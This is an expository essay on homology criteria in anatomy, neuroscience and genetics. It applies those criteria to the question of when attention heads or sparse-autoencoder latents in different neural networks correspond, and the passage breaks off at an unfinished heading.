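The French anatomist Étienne Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire set out the positional criterion in 1818. A part tends to keep its place among its neighbours, and its connections to them, even if its shape and use change beyond recognition. *Field Homology in the Brain of Vertebrates* (Puelles and Garcia-Calero, 2026) gives the noses of elephants and whales as an example. An elephant's long trunk and the blowhole on top of a whale's head both lead to the nasal passages. Geoffroy used the criterion to find a counterpart in fish for the wishbone, which anatomists had thought only birds had. Nerves are also a useful guide, because the same nerves usually supply the same muscles in different species.

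The positional criterion works only if one can already identify the neighbouring structures. For example, someone might match two muscles because they attach to the same bones. Lauder (1994) objects in *Homology, Form, and Function* that this takes the match between the bones for granted, and that matching the bones differently would change the match between the muscles.

The embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer proposed another criterion in 1828: trace each adult structure back through development until the embryos of the two species are so alike that it is obvious whether the precursors are the same. Insects have a chain of nerve clusters along their underside that performs some of the functions of a spinal cord. Von Baer denied that the two are the same organ, because the spinal cord develops from a tube of tissue that only vertebrate embryos have. He also denied that insects' air tubes are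 the same organ as the vertebrate windpipe, because they develop differently even though both carry air.

Structures that are clearly homologous can develop in different ways. Brigandt gives the example of the gut, which forms from the roof of the embryonic gut cavity in sharks, from the floor in lampreys, from both in amphibians, and from a flat disc of cells in reptiles. Structures that are not homologous can also depend on the same gene. A gene called *pax-6* is important for the development of eyes in both insects and vertebrates, although the two kinds of eye did not evolve from a common ancestral eye. The embryologist Gavin de Beer concluded in 1971 that identical genes are neither necessary nor sufficient for homology.

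In the late nineteenth century, biologists using different criteria disagreed sharply about the origin of the paired fins of fish. Anatomists who compared adult skeletons argued that the fins came from the two rearmost gill arches, while embryologists argued that they came from folds of skin along the sides of the body. Brigandt reports that neither side won, and that many young researchers moved into experimental embryology because they thought such questions were "riddled with subjective methods".

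In 1952 the German zoologist Adolf Remane grouped the evidence under three main criteria. The first was position. The second, which he called special quality, was agreement in many details of construction, and it can apply even when the positions differ. For example, the scales in a shark's skin and the teeth in its mouth both have a pulp cavity, a layer of dentine and a hard outer cap. The third was a series of intermediate forms linking two structures that look different. For example, the hammer and the anvil, two small bones in a mammal's middle ear, correspond to the bones of the jaw joint in reptiles. In a series of fossils, these bones become smaller and separate from the jaw, and some of the animals have the old and new jaw joints side by side. Embryonic development supports the same match, since the hammer begins as the rear end of the cartilage in the lower jaw.

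Remane's criteria were not meant to carry equal weight. The zoologists Rieger and Tyler, whose 1985 list of criteria Rohde summarises, called position the most important criterion and recommended always starting with it.

### Patterson's three tests

The palaeontologist Colin Patterson took a different approach in 1982 and set out three tests that a proposed homology could fail.

The *similarity* test requires the two structures to resemble each other in position, construction or development. It covers most of the older criteria.

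The *conjunction* test requires that no animal has both structures. In Patterson's example, finding an angel with both arms and wings would show that human arms and bird wings are not the same structure.

The *congruence* test checks whether a proposed homology fits what other traits imply about ancestry. If several species inherited a trait from one ancestor, they should form a natural group on the family tree. Biologists estimate the tree from many traits together, usually by choosing the one that requires the fewest evolutionary changes, and then check whether the trait in question fits a single origin on that tree.

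Lauder applies this test to a muscle called the dorsal retractor. In sunfish and other neoteleosts, a group that includes more than half of all teleost fish species, it runs from the backbone to the upper jaws in the throat. The bowfin, a distant relative, has what looks like the same muscle, with the same position and connections. But if both inherited it from a common ancestor, the bowfin would have to be a neoteleost that had lost all the other traits the group shares. Far fewer changes are needed if the muscle arose twice. Lauder adds that this conclusion would stand even if the muscles turned out to develop in the same way and from the same genes.

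These are the test results for homology and three common alternatives:

| Relation | Similarity | Conjunction | Congruence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Homology** | pass | pass | pass | human arm and bat wing |
| **Repeated parts** | pass | fail | pass | two neck vertebrae of one animal |
| **Parallelism** | pass | pass | fail | dorsal retractors of sunfish and bowfin |
| **Convergence** | fail | pass | fail | bird wing and insect wing |

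Lauder calls the fish muscles convergent, but under Patterson's scheme they are a case of parallelism because they pass the similarity test. Only the congruence test separates parallelism from homology. Even a close comparison of the two muscles can't show whether they evolved once or twice. Lauder therefore treats position, development and genes as good grounds for proposing a homology, but holds that only the family tree can test it.

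The test is demanding because it needs data on many traits in several species, and it can still end in a tie. Gars, another group of fish, have a retractor muscle like the bowfin's. The muscle might have arisen once, in a shared ancestor, and later disappeared in the teleosts, or it might have arisen separately in gars and bowfins. Both histories require two changes, so Lauder leaves the question open.

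Judging homology by ancestry can also be circular, since biologists build family trees from traits they already take to be homologous. Puelles and Garcia-Calero report that the neuroanatomist Hartwig Kuhlenbeck rejected ancestry as a practical criterion for this reason. Lauder's procedure partly avoids the problem because the tree is based on many traits besides the one being tested, including protein sequences, and a new tree can change an earlier conclusion.

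### Why shared function doesn't count

The classical criteria do not include shared function. Owen defined a homologue as the same organ whatever it does, and Geoffroy and von Baer also separated a part's identity from its use. A shared function can even weaken the case for homology, because it could also explain the similarity. According to Rohde's summary, Rieger and Tyler considered convergence more likely the more closely a similarity is associated with particular environmental conditions.

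Lauder argues that functions can be homologous, though some biologists have held that they can't. A repeatable pattern of muscle activity is a trait like any other, so species can inherit it from a common ancestor. Biologists can check whether they inherited it with the same congruence test they use for bones.

Recordings of electrical activity in the throat muscles of swallowing fish support treating function separately from structure. In both the bowfin and sunfish, another throat muscle starts to contract before the retractor does, even though the retractors have separate origins. The sternohyoideus muscle, by contrast, is homologous in sunfish and grunts but works differently in them. While the fish move prey through the mouth, it is strongly active in grunts and never active in sunfish.

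Lauder argues that biologists can ask whether a function is homologous as well as whether a structure is, and that the two answers may differ. He does not claim that two muscles correspond because they do the same thing.

### The dispute over the bird forebrain

The *pallium* is the upper part of the forebrain. In mammals, its most prominent part is the neocortex, a six-layered sheet of neurons. In birds and reptiles, most of the pallium is a region called the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), where the neurons form clusters instead of layers. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago, and biologists disagree about which part of the mammalian brain corresponds to the DVR.

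The DVR's connections suggest that it corresponds to the neocortex. In a mammal, sensory signals arrive from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, at neurons in layer 4 of the neocortex. They pass to neurons in layers 2 and 3, which combine them, and then to neurons in layers 5 and 6, which send signals out of the cortex. A bird's DVR has three similar stages, but they are in separate regions. Visual signals from the thalamus reach the entopallium, continue to the dorsal nidopallium and leave through the arcopallium.

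Embryonic development suggests a different match. The neocortex grows from the dorsal part of the embryonic pallium and the DVR from the ventral part. In mammals, the ventral part produces mainly the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, and the piriform cortex, which processes smell. Based on the genes active in these embryonic regions, several researchers proposed that the DVR corresponds to the amygdala, to the claustrum (a thin sheet of neurons near the cortex), or to both.

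Connections and gene expression each give some support to both proposals. Faunes, Botelho and colleagues (2015), in *On the hodological criterion for homology*, point out that the amygdala proposal originally came from work on connections in reptiles. Some gene expression favours the neocortex. Suzuki and Hirata (2014), in *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium*, describe chicken neurons that express counterparts of genes specific to particular neocortical layers. *Evolving Roles of Notch Signaling in Cortical Development* reports that zebra finch neurons in a region called L2 receive signals from the thalamus and express the gene *Rorβ*, like neurons in layer 4 of the neocortex.

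Faunes and colleagues argue that connections should determine whether two brain structures correspond, because a structure such as the neocortex consists of many neurons and is defined by its relation to the rest of the nervous system. Similar genes in the embryo, or similar individual cells, are evidence about embryonic regions and cells, which can change independently of the larger structure. They recommend choosing the criteria most appropriate to the structure, rather than accepting whichever match meets the most criteria.

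Puelles and Garcia-Calero emphasize development. They regard two brain regions as homologous if they come from the same field of the embryo, defined by its position in the body plan and the genes active there, even if the adult regions differ. Adult circuits could be similar without having been inherited from a common ancestor (homoplasy). They also note that brains leave almost no fossils, so biologists can't check directly which regions the common ancestor had.

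Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, examined when the neurons in each circuit form. They injected chick embryos at different ages with a label that newly formed cells take up, and looked at where the labelled neurons ended up. In the DVR, the earliest neurons became those that receive signals from the thalamus. In the mouse neocortex, the neurons that receive these signals, in layer 4, form after other neurons. The last neurons to form in the mouse join the circuit in layers 2 and 3, whereas the last ones at the corresponding stage in the chick DVR stay outside the circuit. The hyperpallium, another bird region that researchers had compared with the neocortex, followed a third sequence.

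Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also compared the genes active in individual cells. Inhibitory neurons, which dampen the activity of other neurons, were similar in chicks and mice, but most excitatory neurons had diverged. The researchers concluded that birds and mammals evolved their sensory circuits separately. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), their colleague Marco Grillo compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. Those wings are still homologous as forelimbs, and some of the cell types could likewise be homologous even if the circuits are not.

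The circuits clearly develop differently. To conclude that they also have separate origins, Rueda-Alaña and colleagues openly assume that homologous circuits must share a developmental programme. The vertebrate gut is a counterexample to this as a general rule. Within the brain, the assumption has some support, since circuits in the cerebellum develop in nearly the same order across several species. But anyone who thinks, like Faunes and colleagues, that development can change while a structure remains the same could accept all of Rueda-Alaña and colleagues' measurements and still match the DVR to the neocortex.

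Gene activity in adult cells doesn't give a simple answer either. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (2025) compares cells from chickens, mice and reptiles. Neurons in one bird region, the mesopallium, resemble those of the mammalian claustrum and deep cortical layers, while some in the nidopallium resemble those of the piriform cortex. The hyperpallium and nidopallium lie in different parts of the pallium, but their gene activity becomes more alike late in development. Location in the embryo therefore doesn't always predict what a mature neuron is like. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* (2026) still describes the organisation of the pallium as debated.

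More measurements of the same kinds may not end the dispute, since much of it is about which criterion should prevail when the criteria conflict. A combined score would need a weight for each criterion, and the two sides disagree about those weights.

### Genes and proteins

Biologists rely on similarity scores when they compare genes and proteins. Patterson argued in 1988 that the decisive test is congruence in anatomy but similarity for molecular sequences. Some other biologists still think congruence should be the decisive test for sequences too.

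A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually drawn from 20 standard kinds. If all 20 were equally common, two unrelated chains of 100 amino acids, laid side by side, would match at about 5 positions by chance. The probability of 30 or more matches would be about one in $10^{15}$. Convergence is also a poor explanation for a close match along a whole sequence, because many different sequences can do the same job. Anatomists have no comparable way to calculate how often two unrelated limbs would both have five digits.

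In practice, biologists search for the best alignment among a huge number of candidates, which makes chance matches more common. Search programs such as BLAST correct for this by estimating how many matches with a score of at least $S$ to expect by chance:

$$E = m\,n\,2^{-S}$$

Here $m$ is the length of the query sequence, $n$ is the total length of the sequences in the database, and $S$ is the standardized score in bits. For a protein of 250 amino acids and a database of a billion amino acids in total, we expect about 230 chance matches with a score of 30 or more, but only about 0.0002 with a score of 50 or more. A score of 50 is therefore good evidence of common ancestry, but a score of 30 is almost worthless. The same score becomes weaker evidence as the database grows.

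A high similarity score isn't enough to determine which gene corresponds to which. Fitch distinguishes *orthologous* genes, which diverged when one species split into two, from *paralogous* genes, which diverged after a gene was duplicated. Humans and mice each have genes for the alpha and beta chains of haemoglobin. The human and mouse alpha genes are orthologous, whereas the human alpha and beta genes are paralogous. All of these genes are homologous, so biologists can correctly infer a common origin from a high score and still match the wrong genes. For example, if a species has lost its orthologue of a gene, the highest-scoring match may be a paralogue.

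As a safeguard, biologists often accept two genes as orthologous only if each is the other's best match, the same mutual nearest-neighbour rule used to match latents. This rule can give a wrong match if each species has lost a different copy of a duplicated gene, because the two remaining paralogues can then be each other's best match. Biologists therefore also check whether the genes have the same neighbours on the chromosome, which is Geoffroy's positional criterion applied to DNA.

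## The case for combining several kinds of evidence in networks

Suppose a researcher finds that attention heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a small language model link adjectives to the nouns they describe. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, the cognitive scientist Trott uses this hypothetical result to ask what we could learn from it about other models. Head numbers are arbitrary, so finding the corresponding heads in another model requires some other description of them. In a September 2025 research paper, Trott proposes five criteria for such descriptions and calls them "axes of correspondence".

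Trott takes the idea from neurophysiology. No two brains are wired identically, so neurophysiologists compare cells across animals by the genes they express, their apparent function, the timing of their activity and their connections. Trott mentions evolutionary biology only in passing and doesn't discuss homology, but his list overlaps with the anatomists' criteria, since it includes position, connections and development. The main difference is that he puts function first, whereas Owen and Geoffroy left it out.

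### The five criteria

| Criterion | What should agree | Example of a claim about two models |
|---|---|---|
| **Function** | what the part does | both have heads that do X |
| **Development** | when the part appears in training | in both, these heads appear after 2 billion tokens |
| **Position** | the layer it is in | in both, these heads are halfway through the layers |
| **Relations** | how it interacts with other parts | in both, these heads come one layer after the heads that do Y |
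| **Configuration** | its place or shape in the space of weights or activations | in both, these heads occupy the same region of weight space |

Layers, unlike head numbers, come in a meaningful order, because each layer works on the output of earlier ones. Position can be absolute (always layer 3) or relative (always halfway), and the same absolute position is a different relative position in models of different depths. Trott doesn't regard the list as complete or the criteria as equally important.

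### Induction heads as a test case

Trott's main example is the induction head, which completes "Ada" with "Lovelace" if "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier in the text. For each token, an attention head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it. The head copies more from tokens with larger shares, and researchers say it "attends" to those tokens.

Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by what they do. They feed the model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. When the sequence repeats, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time, and make the model more likely to predict that token. Because the tokens are random, remembering common phrases doesn't help. All of their models with at least two layers, up to 13 billion parameters, had heads that met both criteria.

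The relations of an induction head follow from how attention works. The weight that a head gives to "Lovelace" depends on a vector computed at the current position and another, called the *key*, computed at "Lovelace". In the first layer, that key contains nothing about the neighbouring word. A previous-token head has to add that information before a later head can use it. This is why one-layer models never formed induction heads. To test the explanation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could blend a token's key with the key of the token before it:

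$$k_j \;\rightarrow\; \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. One-layer models with this change learned to use earlier text in the way induction heads allow, and two-layer models learned it sooner than usual. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that such an experiment tests what makes the ability develop, and that removing a head from a trained model cannot test this.

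In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported finding the same pair of heads in two-layer models. When his group replaced the previous-token head's attention with exact attention to the preceding token, they recovered 99% of what the model lost without that head.

However, the same function can come from different wiring. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism. An earlier head attends from the second "Ada" to the first and copies the first one's position. The induction head then moves that position forward by one and attends to the token there. Both circuits produce induction heads, but the relations between their heads differ. Trott writes that induction heads share their relations "by definition", but Olsson and colleagues define them only by what they do, so one has to check their relations.

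The timing of induction heads looks very consistent across models. In Olsson and colleagues' main series of models, from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, the heads formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports similarly consistent timing for several other types of head in the Pythia models.

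This agreement may have more to do with how people train models than with the heads themselves. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size $B$ (the number of text sequences in each training step) and the context size $C$ (the length of each sequence in tokens). The number of training tokens before induction heads appeared closely followed

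$$N = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

where $T$ is a constant of about 570,000. Predicted and observed values correlated at 0.986 for models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. Doubling the batch size delays the heads by about 55% in tokens, and doubling the context size delays them by about 30%. Two models trained with the same settings should therefore develop induction heads at about the same time, and two with different settings needn't, even if the heads are identical. The particular texts seem to matter less. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that induction heads kept developing even when researchers masked 95% of the training samples during the period in which they normally form.

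The relative positions of induction heads vary more between models than Trott suggests when he writes that they tend to be similar. In Olsson and colleagues' small attention-only models, the heads formed in the last layer. In their five- and six-layer models with MLP layers, the heads formed mostly in the second-to-last layer, and in their 24- and 40-layer models, most were in the first half of the network. Relative depth therefore seems useful for matching only between models of roughly the same size.

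As far as Trott knows, nobody has tested induction heads for configuration. Comparing regions of weight space directly would be a problem, because rotating a transformer's internal space changes all the weights without changing what the network computes. A better candidate is a property that rotation doesn't change, and Olsson and colleagues already use one. For each head, they multiply the weights that lead from an attended token to the model's predictions, which gives a matrix that maps tokens to tokens. If the matrix's eigenvalues are mostly positive, attending to a token tends to make the model more likely to predict that same token next. In small attention-only models, this measure agreed well with tests of whether heads copy tokens.

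### Trott's experiment on previous-token heads

Trott tested two of his criteria, development and position, on previous-token heads, which he calls "1-back" heads. He used the Pythia models because their developers released versions trained from several seeds, along with checkpoints (copies of each model saved during training). He examined nine seeds at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), for a total of 36 models, at 16 checkpoints each.

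At every checkpoint, he ran the model on sentences from ten English stories and gave each head a score for each sentence. If $A_h(i,j)$ is the share of attention that head $h$ gives to token $j$ when processing token $i$, the score for a sentence of $n$ tokens is

$$R_h = \frac{A_h(2,1) + A_h(3,2) + \dots + A_h(n,n-1)}{n-1}$$

The sum starts at the second token because the first has nothing before it. For example, a head that gives the preceding token 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 of its attention in a four-token sentence scores 0.8, the average of the three. Trott took the model's highest-scoring head at each checkpoint to trace the model's development.

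Previous-token attention rose sharply near step 1,000 in models of every size, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models, with the training step as its only input, accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores ($R^2 = 0.95$). Trott also correlated the trajectories of every pair of models. The correlation averaged 0.99 between models of the same size trained from different seeds, and 0.95 between models of different sizes. In larger models, previous-token attention systematically started rising slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

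These figures are high, but the measurement is fairly coarse. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so heads that formed at step 520 in one model and step 990 in another would appear to have formed together. Also, the highest-scoring head can change from one checkpoint to the next. The curves show that every model develops at least one strong previous-token head on a similar schedule, but they don't show which head in one model corresponds to which head in another.

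Even when simple heads form on a regular schedule, the abilities that depend on them also may not. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied ten seeds each of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. They looked for the first checkpoint where a model could continue a repeated string, which takes both a previous-token head and a head that copies. That checkpoint varied widely between seeds, and some of the smaller models never learned the task.

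The previous-token heads varied more in which layer they formed in than in when they formed. In the six-layer, 14-million-parameter model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. That is far from random, but agreement across model sizes was low, with only some evidence of a peak in the middle layers. The findings on layer also changed when Trott measured attention to the preceding token divided by attention to the current token, while the findings on timing stayed the same.

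Later work gives position somewhat more support. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small GPT-style models in 26 configurations, with up to 50 seeds for each. They compared heads by the cosine between their attention patterns on the same prompts. When they let each head match any head in any layer of another copy, most of the best matches came from the same layer or a nearby one, but matches in the middle layers were weaker and spread over more layers. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity of the best same-layer matches fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to 0.70 in layer 5.

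Even a simple type of head can appear at very different depths in different model families. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) looked for previous-token heads in three language models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Most were in early layers, but the strongest one was in layer 3 of Pythia, layer 11 of OLMo and layer 8 of OLMoE. Each model had eight or nine heads that met a strict threshold for the type. The type alone therefore isn't enough to match each of Pythia's eight heads to one of OLMo's nine, and a one-to-one pairing would need finer distinctions than those in Trott's experiment.

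Trott acknowledges that previous-token heads are about as simple as heads get, and that he measured only where they attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions. The second limit is more serious, as a study of harder tasks illustrates. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) selected heads by their attention patterns and then ablated them, using the same procedure on four tasks in three models. The procedure worked in every model, but the circuits it identified differed between models.

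### Why agreement on several criteria counts for more

Two parts can easily match on a single criterion by accident. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help a model work out the meaning of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, one head gave an average of 0.76 of its attention to the clarifying word. But that word always came immediately before the ambiguous one, so a previous-token head would also have done well on this test. Timing couldn't distinguish the two kinds of head either, because the model got better at telling meanings apart at around steps 1,000 to 2,000, when previous-token heads also form. Rivière and Trott therefore changed the sentences, for example by putting "kind of" between the two words. The small model's candidate heads did poorly after such changes,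 while several heads in the 410-million-parameter model still attended to the right word.

Two different features are much less likely to agree by accident on several independent criteria than on one. From activations alone, a researcher might confuse a fur detector with a detector for dogs' bodies. But the fur detector, unlike the dog detector, should feed into its network's output for cats. It would also be odd for both to form at the same point in training and in the same layer. The two would match on all these criteria only through several unrelated coincidences, whereas two detectors for the same feature should match without any.

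By the same reasoning, the agreement in layer depth supports Wang and colleagues' pairing of latents only because the score they used to pair them did not include depth.

Olsson and colleagues use an argument of this form for a different purpose. They observe that induction heads appear during the same short period when models become much better at using earlier text, and call it "highly improbable" that this would happen by chance in so many models. They also identify the argument's weak point, that the two changes could have a common cause. For instance, both might occur when the model first learns to combine the work of different layers.

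The same objection applies to Trott's criteria. An induction head that relies on a previous-token head must come later in the network, so agreement on relations implies something about position. It also can't work until the previous-token head has formed, which ties relations to timing. And if batch size and context size largely determine the timing, all induction heads in models with the same settings will form at about the same time, including those that aren't counterparts. Five agreements may therefore provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones. Trott doesn't say how to calculate their combined weight or what to do when the criteria conflict.

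### Objections and replies

Trott considers the objection that interpretability researchers should simply study individual models, and so don't need a theory of what generalises. He replies that the field does look for general findings in practice, and would be far less tractable without them. Another objection is that automated tools may soon find the circuits in each new model directly. Trott answers that researchers would then have a huge number of separate results and still need concepts to describe how those results agree and differ.

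He replies to the complaint that his case study is too easy by saying heChose an easy case deliberately, because if researchers couldn't establish a correspondence for simple heads in retrained copies of one model, they could hardly hope to do so elsewhere. That is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but success in an easy case is weak evidence about hard ones. Bali and colleagues found that heads matched less well across seeds as prompts got longer, and they tested only prompts of 5 to 50 tokens.

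The approach is also difficult to apply in practice because most developers don't release extra seeds or training checkpoints. Trott accepts this but points to exceptions such as Pythia and OLMo 2, and notes that researchers can study position and relations without checkpoints. But outside researchers can't use development as a criterion for most other models.

The most important objection is that shared function is enough to establish a correspondence. If two heads do the same thing, when they formed and which layer they are in may seem irrelevant. Trott replies that he never claimed the other criteria were necessary. He says they describe further similarities and differences, and that agreement on them makes a correspondence more credible. He concedes that function is "probably the only strictly necessary axis" for saying that two circuits implement the same function, because different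 systems often perform the same computation in different ways.

Put like that, the concession is close to a truism, and it leaves open whether two parts must share a function to be the same part. Anatomists don't require this, since they count the bat's wing and the human arm as the same part even though one is used for flying and the other for handling things. Trott's other criteria could in principle pick out two heads in different networks that have the same position, history and connections but do different jobs. He doesn't say whether he would count them as counterparts.

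## The case for judging by causal effect alone

Trott treats position, timing and the other criteria as further evidence alongside function, though he concedes that only function may be strictly necessary. On the causal view, only function counts. Two parts correspond if removing them, or changing them in the same way, has the same effect on their networks' behaviour. A high cosine similarity or a matching layer is useful only if it helps to predict what an intervention would do.

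Such predictions can fail. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compares a good SAE with a deliberately degraded one, using 22 features and the latent that best matches each. In the good SAE, ablating the matched latent typically changed its feature about 169 times as much as it changed everything else. In the degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 ablations had no effect, because the latent wasn't active when its feature was present. One of those 17 latents had a cosine of 0.92 with its feature, above the study's cutoff of 0.90 for a successful match. Across both SAEs, the cosine and the logarithm of the ablation effect correlated at 0.66, so the cosine is a useful but unreliable guide to causal effect.

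*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) applies the causal view to separately trained networks. It uses matrices to transfer activity between two networks in both directions, then checks how each behaves with the transferred activity. The networks count as similar if the transfers preserve behaviour, whether or not their activations correlate.

### Removing a latent and its match

Li tested directly whether latents that look alike also have the same effect. He froze a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into a set of vectors, and trained five SAEs on one of its layers from different seeds. He paired their latents by one-to-one matching on the decoder cosine. Then he ablated a latent, ran the remaining layers and recorded the change in every output vector. He did the same with the latent's match in another SAE and compared the two changes. If $\delta$ is the change from ablating the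 first latent and $\delta'$ the change from ablating its match, the output error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

where the sums run over the test images. A pair passes this *output test* if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change. For example, a match whose ablation pushes the output in the right direction but only half as far has an error of exactly 0.25. A match whose ablation does nothing has an error of 1.

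Li ran the test on two encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, with 2,560 matched pairs in each of three settings:

| Encoder and layer | Latents per SAE | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) |

He chose the bound of 0.25 before measuring these settings. The share for DINOv2's layer 6 would be 7.5% with a bound of 0.1 and 16.3% with a bound of 0.5, but the order of the three settings would be the same with either.

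The controls show that pairs rarely pass by accident. When Li matched latents to SAEs whose directions stayed random, no pair passed in any setting. When he matched them to SAEs trained on random noise with the same overall statistics as the real activations, one pair in 5,120 passed. None of 4,608 pairs passed when he shuffled the matches among the real SAEs' latents.

One possible reason for the many failures is that a latent in one SAE is split into several in another. Li tested this by replacing each match with a weighted sum of latents from the second SAE, chosen to imitate the first SAE's latent as closely as possible. This helped very little. For DINOv2's layer 11, the number of passes rose from 1,790 to 1,852.

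Since the encoder stayed fixed and only the SAEs differed, the pass rates don't show whether two separately trained encoders contain the same features. The test would also be hard to extend to that case, because the formula subtracts one output change from another, which requires both outputs to be in the same space. Two vision encoders generally don't meet this condition, though two language models with the same vocabulary do, since both give a probability for every possible next token.

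### Why the same direction isn't enough

Li also derived a test that needs less compute. It compares what the two latents add to the layer itself, without running the later layers. The test depends on the decoder cosine $c$, the code cosine $\rho$ and a ratio $r$. The code cosine measures how closely the latents' activations agree across all the positions in the images. The ratio is the overall strength of the match's activations divided by the overall strength of the first latent's.

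The squared size of the difference between two vectors is the sum of their squared sizes minus twice their inner product. Here the inner product contains both cosines, because each latent adds its activation times its direction. Dividing by the squared size of the first latent's contribution gives the layer error:

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Suppose the two latents are equally strong, so $r = 1$. If their directions nearly agree ($c = 0.95$) but the latents are often active in different places ($\rho = 0.60$), the error is $2 - 2 \times 0.95 \times 0.60 = 0.86$, far above the bound. If both cosines are 0.95, the error is about 0.20 and the pair passes.

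The bound is stricter than the cutoff used in several studies, which count two latents as the same if their decoder cosine is at least 0.7. A pair at that cutoff can't pass the layer test, even if both latents are active in exactly the same places. With $c = 0.7$ and $\rho = 1$, the formula gives a lowest possible error of 0.51, at $r = 0.7$.

Li checked the extreme case by copying each SAE and giving each decoder direction the activation rule of a different latent. Each latent and its copy then had a decoder cosine of 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed the output test.

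However, similarity predicts the causal result well if one measures enough of it. Li's *cosine rule* predicts a pass if the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the cosine between the latents' encoder weights is at least 0.71. It was wrong for only 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. The layer error, which Li added after seeing the main results, was wrong for 23 to 34, and it also did better on new images and on a new sample of latents. So for latents in a single frozen network, the output test and a good enough similarity score rarely disagree. A defender of the causal view can reply that Li had to run the output test on other pairs to set the cosine cutoffs.

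The later layers can also magnify a small difference. One pair had a layer error of 0.178, well within the bound, but an output error of 0.451. Li confirmed this on images not used to select the pair. Such cases are rare, but in them a researcher would wrongly assume that an edit carries over.

### Comparing algorithms without interpreting them

The output test compares single latents. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, instead ask whether two whole models perform a task by the same algorithm, without working out what that algorithm is. They start from the principle that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Since nobody can list every implementation, they sample some. Their score, *congruity*, takes four steps:

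1. In each model, find the components that have no causal role in the task, and change or remove some of them. This produces a variant that should still perform the task in the same way.
2. Run the models and variants on the same inputs and record their hidden activations. The distance between two networks is the error left when a linear map predicts each one's activations from the other's.
3. Give one point if the first model is at least as close to its own variant as to the second model. Give another if the second model is at least as close to its own variant as to the first.
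4. Repeat this $n$ times with new variants, add up the points to get $s$, and compute $1 - |s/n - 1|$.

If the models use the same algorithm, each should look like just another variant of the other. Each model would then be closer to its own variant than to the other model about half the time, which makes $s$ about equal to $n$ and the score about 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, $s$ is $2n$ and the score is 0. With 16 points in 10 rounds, the score is 0.4.

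Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on networks whose algorithms they knew. Each network had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six algorithms for this task by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and turned each into 100 transformers with different architectures and weights. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it seems to reflect how similar the algorithms are.

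They then turned to *indirect-object identification*, a standard task in circuit research. Given the text "Anna and Tom met at the station. Anna handed the ticket to", for example, the model should continue with "Tom". Earlier studies had found that the small and medium GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and that Pythia models of various sizes share another. Congruity scores were largely consistent with this, averaging 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. However, two of the Pythia models scored higher than expected against a GPT-2 model, and Sun and Toneva don't know why. If the result holds up, researchers could study a circuit in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply what they learn to one with 2.8 billion.

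This method uses interventions only to produce the variants, and bases its decision on how similar the activations are. Sun and Toneva also proved that, under certain assumptions, this similarity limits how different the two algorithms can be, and vice versa. The method's success therefore supports the similarity-score view at least as much as the causal one. But Sun and Toneva always compare a similarity score with the similarity between a model and its own variants. This is a sensible precaution because, even in linear networks, similarity in activations need not match similarity in function.

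When Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2's ordinary next-word prediction with its ability to name parts of speech, congruity was 0.48, higher than the average between two sorting algorithms. So probably no single threshold means "same algorithm" in every setting. The formula can also give a misleading 1. If the first model is always closer to its own variant and the second never is, $s$ equals $n$, just as it does for two identical algorithms. Even a correct score doesn't identify which head or latent in one model corresponds to which in the other.

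### The clock and the pizza

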